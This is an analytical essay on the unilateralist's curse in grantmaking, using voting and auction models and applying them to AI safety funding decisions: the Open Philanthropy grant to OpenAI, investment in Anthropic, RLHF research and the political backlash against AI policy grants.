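In the basic model, each funder pays for any project it judges to be good. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational funders would not behave this way. The argument comes from a 1998 model of jury voting by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can force an acquittal, just as any one funder can make a grant happen. One juror's vote therefore matters only when all the others vote guilty. A juror who realises this may vote guilty despite doubts, because in that situation everyone else has found the evidence convincing.

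Suppose 15 funders consider a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the benefit if it is good equals the harm if it is bad. Each funder has a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. A favourable signal triples the odds that the project is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by three.

If all 15 funders follow their signals, a funder with a favourable signal changes the outcome only when the other 14 have declined, which means they all had unfavourable signals. The odds are then about 1.6 million to one (3^13) against the project, so the funder should decline. Every other funder can reason the same way, so always following the signal is not stable.

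Never funding anything is also unstable. If the other funders would decline regardless of their signals, a funder learns nothing about the project from their refusals. A funder with a favourable signal should then trust it and fund the project.

The stable outcome lies in between. Each funder declines after an unfavourable signal, and after a favourable one it pays with some probability x. If there are n funders and signals are right with probability p, paying and declining are equally good when

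p × (1 − p·x)^(n−1) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)·x)^(n−1)

The left side is the chance, if the project is good, that this funder's signal is favourable and all the others decline. The right side is the same chance if the project is bad. With 15 funders and 75% accuracy, each funder acts on about 15% of its favourable signals (x ≈ 0.15). The 14 refusals together are then as strong as one unfavourable signal, so they exactly cancel the funder's own favourable one. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, because the choice is partly random, and an equilibrium, because no funder can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

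| How the 15 funders decide | Chance that a bad project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts on about 15% of favourable signals | 43% | 82% |
| One funder, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 98% |

The worst feature of the curse is that when funders follow their own signals, a bad project becomes almost certain to go ahead as the number of funders grows. In equilibrium, though, the chance stays between 42% and 44% for any number of funders from two upwards.

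But 15 rational funders acting separately make the wrong decision about 30% of the time, compared with 25% if one funder decided for all of them and about 2% if they took a majority vote. The post also recommends collaboration. Its argument therefore supports acting independently mainly when funders cannot consult one another, or when consulting would be too slow or reveal something dangerous.

The results also depend on how much harm a bad project would do. If the harm would be twice the possible gain, each funder should act on only about 6% of its favourable signals. A bad project then goes ahead 19% of the time, but a good one only 48%. If the harm would be more than three times the gain, a single signal of this quality would not justify the grant even for a lone funder.

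A funder could follow this strategy without choosing projects at random. In practice, evidence varies in strength, so the funder could back only the most convincing of the projects it likes. That amounts to the higher threshold that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and it works better than random choice because the most convincing evidence is usually the most reliable.

### What the funders have to know

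The calculation assumes that the funders initially agree on how likely the project is to be good, and that their signals are independent and equally accurate. It also assumes that each funder knows how many funders there are and expects the others to make the same calculation.

Misjudging the number of funders can lead them to fund too many bad projects or too few good ones. If each of the 15 funders believes there are only five, it will act on about 43% of its favourable signals, and a bad project will go ahead 82% of the time. If there are really five funders and each believes there are 15, a bad project will go ahead only 17% of the time, but a good one will go ahead only 44% of the time.

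The case against naive behaviour does not require funders to start with identical beliefs. Suppose one funder is 90% sure that the project is good before it sees any signal. If the other 14 follow their signals and all decline, this funder should still conclude that the project is almost certainly bad, even if its own signal is favourable. Different starting beliefs matter more if the other 14 act on only 15% of their favourable signals, because their refusals are then weak evidence. The optimist will still be 90% sure after taking them into account, and will act on every favourable signal. This one funder raises the chance that a bad project goes ahead from 43% to 55%.

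Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can make such calculations. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* presents a more hopeful view, citing research on juries and auctions in which people seemed to behave roughly as the theory predicts.

### Evidence from juries and auctions

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran mock juries of three or six people. Some juries needed a majority to convict and others had to be unanimous, and only some could deliberate first. Under the unanimity rule, many jurors voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. This is equivalent to a funder declining a project it privately likes.

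The verdicts fitted the theory less well. It predicts that unanimous juries will convict more innocent people than majority juries, but in the experiment they convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and her co-authors could explain both the votes and the verdicts by assuming that jurors sometimes make mistakes. When conviction requires unanimity, one mistaken vote is enough to acquit. Similarly, one funder's mistaken approval is enough to make a grant, so a group whose members mostly understand the problem may still fund too much.

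*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher standard of proof than earlier studies. Its results fit a growing body of research showing that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. The study also cites a proof by the economists Dekel and Piccione that the same equilibrium can arise when jurors vote one after another. That makes the model more relevant to funders, who seldom decide at the same moment.

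Oil companies face a similar problem with far more money at stake. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied US government auctions of drilling rights off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Companies could survey the seabed before an auction but could not drill, so their estimates of an area's value often differed widely. They submitted sealed bids, and the highest usually won. The paper used production records up to 1991 to estimate the true value of the 1,260 areas that attracted bids, and concentrated on 12 large companies and consortia that had made about 80% of the bids.

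To measure the winner's curse, they compared the average value of all areas that received a bid of a given size with the average value of the areas that a bid of that size won. The difference was $2.73 million (in 1982 dollars) where no more than six of the large bidders were likely competitors, and $6.13 million where more than six were. A bidder that ignored the curse would therefore have lost the most where competition was strongest.

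Most of the large companies seem to have allowed for it. As a group, they offered less at every bid level than the areas won at that price were worth on average, and they earned about the same profit whether competition was strong or weak. When competition was strong, they also adjusted their bids by about the right amount, except at very low and very high bids. When competition was weak, they tended to bid too much for the more expensive areas, apparently because they had overestimated what those areas were worth.

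Texaco was an exception. Its bids were higher than the average value of the areas it bid on, even before allowing for the curse. A few such exceptions among funders could undo much of the others' caution. If three of the 15 funders acted on every favourable signal while the rest acted on 15% of theirs, a bad project would go ahead 73% of the time.

Oil companies also had advantages that funders usually lack. They employed scouts to watch their rivals, so they knew who was interested in an area but not which sites those rivals had rejected. A winner had five years to explore, and drilling showed whether there was any oil. Grantmakers may wait much longer to learn whether a policy campaign or research programme did good, and may never find out.

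People without that experience often do worse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the results of a 1994 laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which a buyer made an offer to a seller who knew more about an item's value. In one version, buyers who ignored what the seller's acceptance revealed would bid too much, and the average offer was 3.78 when the best bid was about 3. In a second version, the same mistake would lead to low bids, and the average offer was 0.74 when the best bid was about 1. In a third, the mistake made no difference, and the average offer was 2.03 when the best bid was 2.

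A later paper, *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021), reported more encouraging results from games in which one player knew more than the other. Many of the less informed players allowed for what the other's choice would reveal, and more did so once the researchers removed their uncertainty about how the other player would behave. They also responded more strongly when the choice revealed bad news than when it revealed good news, which the researchers linked to how people learn from results. Funders could reduce similar uncertainty about each other's behavior by publishing what they refuse to fund and why.

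The experiments by Lewis and colleagues are the most direct test of the curse, and their participants usually acted alone too often. Their real-world example is the team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon, but it took only one team to make the genome public.

Baldava's simulation of one of these experiments shows why average caution can be misleading. The simulated players differ widely in how confident they must be before they act. In a group of 50, there is about a 75% chance that at least one player will act on a clue that is only 51% likely to be right. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increases the confidence the average player requires by only about four percentage points. Funders could have the same problem if most were careful and a few were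 not.

### Whether history favours people who act alone

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people already face too much pressure to conform. They want to agree with those around them and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk punishments from lost funding to execution. The post argues that a principle of conformity would further hinder progress, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should instead explain the specific harm it might do.

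The post names several people who did good by acting alone. Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need. Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler saved Jewish workers from the Nazis. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, since mavericks often began what people now regard as important progress against the wishes of their contemporaries and existing institutions. According to the post, they acknowledged in their 2013 draft that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials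 with access presumably thought a leak would do no good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

However, most of these examples do not fit the model, which assumes that everyone has the same goal and disagrees only about how to achieve it. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, and Nazi officials did not share Schindler's. A reader made a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. The Church did not share Galileo's values, and many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. Petrov's case supports letting one person stop a dangerous act at least as much as letting one person start something.

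Semmelweis is a better example, because the doctors who rejected his advice also wanted their patients to live. But the hospital would have lost little by trying his advice, even if he had been wrong. His success is a good reason to back unpopular ideas that can be tested with little risk, but a weaker reason to ignore warnings of serious harm from people who share the funder's goals.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the principle might have allowed Ellsberg's leak if the imaginary vote had included outsiders. That flexibility also makes the principle easier to abuse, because a funder could justify almost any grant by choosing whose votes to count.

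People may also remember successes better than failures. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes of people who acted alone may have been rarer than their failures but more extreme. If so, history exaggerates how often such people were right, but they could still have done more good than harm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 unilateral acts each do 100 units of good and the other 95 each do one unit of harm. The net result is 405 units of good. If the 95 each do six units of harm instead, the net result is 70 units of harm, though a list of famous successes would look the same.

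Many failures of people who acted alone have been forgotten. The historical record also omits much of what was lost through deference, because when conformity stops a good project, nobody sees what it would have achieved.

Some unilateral acts are hard to judge even after decades. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an extraordinarily powerful explosion. He told no one at first, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he told colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he believed he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision to tell colleagues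 was a mistake.

They also argue that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. That deference is probably weaker in science now, since researchers win prizes for being original and first. It may be weaker still among hits-based funders, who consider a willingness to go against expert opinion part of their method.

### When one mistake could be catastrophic

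The historical argument is least reliable where the possible harm is larger than any in the past. One reader of the post argued that inventors used to affect mainly the timing of events, because somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun, but that a new invention might now decide whether humanity survives. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same.

A long run of good results would not settle whether funders should act independently, because a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet could still outweigh them all. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that ended civilisation, so no track record could include one.

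The post replies that in areas such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. But altruists have sometimes acted alone in those areas. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and ending the secrecy mattered more than the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

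The historical case for dissent is stronger for grants that work by persuasion. If a funder pays for an unpopular argument, everyone else is free to reject it, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic. When one reader suggested the printing press as an earlier technology that gave individuals great influence, another replied that a text changes little unless its readers accept it. A published argument can still help someone who wants to do harm, however.

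Even where the danger is great, funders need to form their own opinions. One reader advised them to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", partly because of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. When forecasters who usually disagree reach the same conclusion, their agreement is strong evidence. In the 15-funder example, three independent favourable signals make a project 96% likely to be good. If two of the three funders had copied the first, the figure would be 75%, because copied opinions add no evidence.

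### Where society already has safeguards

Armstrong thinks society can often manage the curse, and gives business as an example. If most people think a new business is worthless, its founder should expect it to fail, but society may still gain when many people try. Markets, courts and universities can produce good results even when the people in them are biased or mistaken. Armstrong compares this to an argument named after the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions reflect what societies have learned from earlier problems.

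For example, many cities could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that one would do so against the world's objections, because countries are used to negotiating over such matters. The negotiations would also lead them to share their estimates of the costs and benefits.

Sometimes the safeguards are missing or unsuitable. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had little ability to control pollution, and the results were disastrous. Armstrong also criticises scientists who studied altered flu viruses for relying on a system designed for ordinary laboratory risks, in which researchers with similar priorities reviewed the work. Rare disasters provide little data, so people have to rely on models, which can produce very different estimates. The most optimistic estimate may then be far too optimistic,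 which makes the curse worse.

How quickly a project spreads matters too. Armstrong argues that a large technology company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it if it proves popular but harmful. Regulators can more easily deal with a small company's product after release, so the small company has less need to worry about the curse.

Even in AI, where Armstrong urges extra caution, grants differ in how much lasting harm they could do. If a seminar on AI safety turns out to be useless, its funder can stop paying and little harm is done. A grant that helps a large developer release a powerful system sooner could have effects that no later grant can reverse. A funder could reasonably support the seminar on its own judgment but consult its peers before helping the developer.

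## Whether grants made for safety have sped up AI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. The grant, paid at $10 million a year, was far larger than any Open Philanthropy had made to groups working only on AI risk. OpenAI was working mostly on making AI more capable at the time, so the grant has become a leading example in arguments over whether safety grants have brought dangerous AI closer.

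### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the grant's benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the work the money would pay for. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The seat gave him a vote and an early view of OpenAI's plans, though one director cannot decide much alone.

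Open Philanthropy's reasoning was typical of hits-based giving. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only studied the risks. A funder with close ties to OpenAI could respond to events that nobody could foresee in 2017. Safety research would also gain standing if a leading laboratory took it seriously.

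Open Philanthropy mentioned two general dangers of AI, unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer, but it believed OpenAI had since adopted a similar view. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the grant itself might bring powerful AI sooner. It expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own".

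Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People this close are prone to making the same errors, though Open Philanthropy also consulted other organisations, including some focused on safety.

### What the grant may have done

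Critics point first to the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was around $32 million. Each yearly payment from the grant equalled nearly a third of that. But the grant sped up research only if other donors would not have given the money instead, and Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of income. If the grant did make a difference, it was probably before 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the whole grant.

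Recruitment may have mattered more. Critics think the relationship encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, where some worked on safety and others made the models stronger. One defender of the grant agreed that these employees' work had a much larger effect than $30 million, but doubted that most of them joined because of the grant.

The grant also lent OpenAI some credibility. Critics call this "safety-washing", meaning a company uses its association with safety advocates to look more careful than it is. One of these critics admits they don't know how much it mattered.

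The critics have a stronger case on governance. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was on the board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the directors reportedly acted partly over safety concerns, but nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

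Defenders reply that nobody could have been sure of this outcome in 2017, or even during the crisis, when traders on prediction markets thought Altman might stay away for good. The day after his dismissal, one defender wrote that the grant still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-minded directors. He returned within days, which shows how quickly a grant's apparent success can change when its value depends on a few board seats.

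The board seat may have done good before it was lost. Defenders believe it increased OpenAI's emphasis on alignment, and one thought the company's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years had justified the grant. A critic pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's total grew 4.2-fold each year, as the computing power used to train leading models had been growing, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work. Board meetings are private, so outsiders cannot tell what Karnofsky achieved there or what OpenAI would have done without him.

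Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the dangers than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also distinguished the value of OpenAI from the value of the grant, much of which was meant to come from having a role in early decisions. The same distinction applies to criticism of the grant, because OpenAI may have done harm without the grant adding to it.

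### The break-even point

In one debate about the grant, a defender said that speeding up AI progress by 0.001% would be an amazingly good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but thought the real speed-up was far larger. An opponent guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could change their mind.

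The two effects are easier to compare when both are measured as changes in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and that a grant's safety benefits remove 0.05 points. If the grant brings powerful AI forward by *m* months, then

net change in risk = 0.1 × *m* − 0.05 percentage points

The grant leaves the risk unchanged if it speeds up AI by half a month. It lowers the risk by about 0.03 points if the speed-up is one week, and raises it by 0.05 points if the speed-up is one month.

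On these figures, the grant would do more good than harm if the opponent's own guess were right. Taking 0.1% off a 20-year wait brings AI forward by about a week and adds 0.024 points of risk, less than half of what the grant removes. But the defender also estimated that people with long-term concerns about AI had sped it up by between six months and three years by working at OpenAI. If they sped it up by six months, the grant would do net harm if it caused more than about 8% of the speed-up. If they sped it up by three years, the limit would be 1.4%. Nobody has shown whether the grant's share exceeded either limit.

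The break-even point depends heavily on the other two inputs. The illustrative sum is in the middle of this table, and the other entries use inputs five times larger or smaller.

| Risk the grant removes | If a lost month adds 0.02 points | If it adds 0.1 points | If it adds 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.5 months | 0.1 months | 0.02 months |
| 0.05 points | 2.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.1 months |
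| 0.25 points | 12.5 months | 2.5 months | 0.5 months |

The limit ranges from less than a day to more than a year. Few people could defend an estimate of either input to within a factor of five, so two funders who agreed on the exact speed-up could still disagree about whether the grant did good. Some people think it was better to release OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 early. On their view, an early month of speed-up may have lowered the risk, and the grant would need no safety benefit to justify it.

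### The investment in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was also one of the first investors in OpenAI's rival Anthropic and served as a non-voting observer on its board. Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In a New York Times story published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing" (reposted in Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He now thinks AI is moving too fast and wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down.

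The couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500 million and reported that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns. The stake was worth billions by the time of the listing, which Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expected to create many new donors. A spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

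Moskovitz's worry about the pace of AI does not show that his investment increased it. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, argues that its founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they preferred investors like him because they did not want a venture capitalist's desire for profit to shape their early strategy. Tallinn spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety, so they also increase what he can give.

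If Tallinn is right that the money was easy to replace, the investment did little to speed up AI or to create whatever good Anthropic has done. The investors' particular contribution would then be their influence on the company's strategy and the approval their names signalled. Tallinn concedes that safety-minded backers may have helped with early recruitment. The researcher Wei Dai declined to invest, mainly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, but also because owning shares might bias his judgment.

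Anthropic argues for building powerful AI on the grounds that others will build it anyway, so at least one leading developer should be careful, and its success should put pressure on the rest. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. A sympathetic commenter argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, only people who worry less will be left to do so. In this view, who builds AI matters more than the few months by which a boycott might delay it.

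There is some evidence that rivals copied Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a "responsible scaling policy" describing the precautions it would take as its models became stronger, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. But the British government had asked leading companies for such policies ahead of a summit on AI safety, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example. Critics also consider the policies too weak, since a company can change them when they become burdensome.

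However, competition from Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to move faster. Several of its founders had led the work on GPT-3, and it later released models that could do things ChatGPT could not. One critic recalls that Moskovitz had believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, while some employees described this as a strategic priority at the time and never a commitment. If the recollection is accurate, Moskovitz may have expected the company he helped start to move more slowly than it did.

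Some former allies of Anthropic now oppose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Others still join the company, including Carlsmith (2025), who announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of its model Claude after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy.

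Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problem, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they cannot. The break-even calculation also depends on whether those methods work. If Anthropic's example and research removed one percentage point of risk, they would offset ten months of speed-up, assuming each month adds 0.1 points. If its methods cannot work on the most dangerous systems, the benefit may be close to zero, and even a short speed-up would increase overall risk.

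### Human-feedback training

Funders can also speed up AI by paying for research that makes it both safer and more useful. The main dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems on people's preferences. To train a language model this way, people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error to give answers that the second model scores highly.

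Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, published an influential early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down as rules, a central problem in alignment. OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, which plainly improved the product. In the company's own tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a rush of investment.

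In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He argues that RLHF mattered little to commercial progress, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well and simpler fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He also argues that, as models improved, it became increasingly certain that others would develop RLHF anyway. He thinks safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities was small, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

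He also argues that holding the method back would have created an "overhang", a gap between what AI systems can do and what people realise they can do. Progress would have been slower at first, then more abrupt once somebody closed the gap. In the break-even sum, a month lost early may therefore count for less than a month lost later, when researchers have stronger systems to study and less time to react.

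Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from an AI safety company, disputes both arguments. It argues that few people worked at the forefront of AI before ChatGPT and commercial pressure was weak, so others might have taken years to reach an idea that looked obvious to Christiano. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a model write out its reasoning step by step. A small group of users knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and laboratories began training models to use it only after that. Conjecture also sees no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities.

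It adds that small accelerations add up. If 50 researchers each brought AI forward by only a week, because someone else would soon have done the same work, together they could bring it forward by almost a year. But the weeks add up this way only if the contributions are independent. Christiano believes that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, in which case the total would be much smaller.

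Conjecture also claims that a small step early on an exponential curve can have large effects later, but this depends on what the step changes. If the capability of AI doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5% brings every later milestone forward by about 0.8 months. This lead disappears if someone else would have made the same discovery before the milestone. It grows if the early gain also raises the rate of progress, for example by attracting investors and skilled staff. ChatGPT attracted both, so RLHF may have had a larger effect than the direct improvement to the product. How much larger depends on how soon another company would have released something similar.

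Because such work is open to the unilateralist's curse, Conjecture wants overwhelming evidence in its favor. If the critics are right about RLHF, that standard would prevent a similar mistake. It would also rule out much alignment research, since methods that make a system do what people want usually make it more useful.

### A fund manager's doubts

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund was less sure about such research than either side. Writing in a personal capacity, the manager called RLHF the strongest candidate for technical safety work whose overall effect is unclear. The manager also thought the wider community worried about AI had very likely helped cause some of the worst accelerations of the previous decade, for example through an introduction between DeepMind's founders and their first investor. A reader replied that nearly all of the damage came from people who went to work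 on capabilities directly, and almost none from safety research. If the reader is right, funders should worry more about the companies and careers they encourage than about the safety research they fund.

The manager doubted that any project aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing net good. A funder who made 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, would do net good about 97% of the time. But the manager warned that grants in one field often rest on the same beliefs. If all 100 depended on whether safety staff make AI companies more careful, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of net good would stay at 60%.

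The fund had not kept good track of harm, so its record was not enough to settle the question. The manager could not name the fund's ten worst grants or estimate how bad they were, though the fund was working on this.

### Evidence that could narrow the inputs

OpenAI's accounts and its letters to donors from 2016 and 2017 could show whether it would have replaced the $30 million. Employees could say why they joined and where they would otherwise have worked, although pride or shame about the choice may distort their memories. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more fully at the end, partly to assess whether the partnership had produced concrete changes at OpenAI, so those reviews and the board's minutes would be better evidence of influence than outsiders' guesses.

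An experiment could test part of the dispute over RLHF. Researchers could train one model on human preferences and a similar one only on good examples, then measure how many months of ordinary progress separate them. A small gap would support Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. The experiment could not show how soon someone else would have invented RLHF, but the dates when rival laboratories began similar work would give some indication.

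The answer also depends on what drives AI progress. If computing power matters most, critics should look at what OpenAI could buy with the early money. If research ideas and skilled staff matter more, they should look at what safety researchers published and whom the grant helped to recruit. And if AI now speeds up its own development, a small early gain could have grown larger.

That last effect is hard to measure. A reader of Redwood Research's blog reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had made better data on it a priority. The reader also criticised two common measures, how much AI speeds up a company's current work and what fraction of the work it does, because having AI changes which work a company takes on. A team might use AI to run ten times as many minor experiments without finishing its next model any sooner. A more informative measure would be how long a company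 needs to reach a fixed level of performance with and without AI's help.

No experiment can measure how much the risk of catastrophe rises if AI arrives a month sooner, since that depends on what governments and researchers would have done with the month. For a small research grant, a rough upper limit may be enough. If a project would bring AI forward by at most a day, and each month adds at most 0.5 percentage points of risk, the speed-up adds less than 0.02 points. The funder then only has to judge whether the project's safety benefit is larger than that. Nobody has found a comparably tight limit for a grant that helps to establish a leading AI company.

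## Whether funding AI policy work provokes a harmful backlash

Grants for AI policy pay for research on possible laws, advisers in government offices and public campaigns. If a grant offends lawmakers, they may stop trusting the whole field, including groups it didn't fund. Critics on the left and right have attacked AI safety funders since 2023, and the Trump administration joined them in September 2026. It is much less clear whether the grants caused the attacks or the attacks changed any law.

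### How one grant can cost every group in the field

Officials rarely have time to study every organisation that advises them, so they may judge many groups by what they have heard about a few. Suppose 20 groups each do 10 units of good a year by advising lawmakers. A grant to one of them would do 4 more units of good, but it also has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that makes all 20 groups a quarter less effective for a year. The scandal would reduce the good they do by 50 units, so the expected loss is 5 units and the grant does more harm than good on average.

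A funder that supports only that one group, and looks only at its own grantees, sees a gain of 4 and an expected loss of 0.25. A funder that judged grants this way would turn this one down only if it paid for more than 80% of the field. A funder that cares about the whole field would want to count all 5 units of expected loss, but it might never learn of the damage, because the other groups might notice only that a senator's office has stopped returning their calls.

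Grants unrelated to AI can also provoke a backlash against AI policy work. In September 2026, a memo accusing effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families" circulated in the White House, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving funds work on both shrimp welfare and AI safety. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that "being weird is a cost", but that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case even if most voters would not back them. The reputational harm may extend to AI policy groups with no interest in shrimp.

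### Paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's policy grants. It focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. When the article appeared, Horizon fellows were working for four senators active on AI or biosecurity, two from each party, and in the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

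The larger sums went to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND, which advises the government on security, received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Around the same time, a RAND researcher sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was unfinished and that the grants did not influence its recommendations.

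Nobody disputes that these payments were made, but critics and Open Philanthropy disagree about their purpose. Critics told Politico that the network drew Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Some also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties, from smaller competitors. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided and argued that rules for the most advanced systems would fall hardest on the richest companies. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to require licences, but an Anthropic co-founder opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". The companies' positions therefore don't show a shared plan, though a funder with honest motives could still support a rule that helps large companies.

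The complaint about influence has better support. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner reported that RAND's chief executive told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. Policy grants are supposed to have effects like these, but someone who distrusts the funder will see them as evidence of capture.

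The accusation also spread easily from one political side to the other. Several of the critics in Politico's story wanted stricter rules for technology companies. When the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story, it called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed", even though the funder had placed fellows with senators from both parties.

### From "regulatory capture" to "Americanism"

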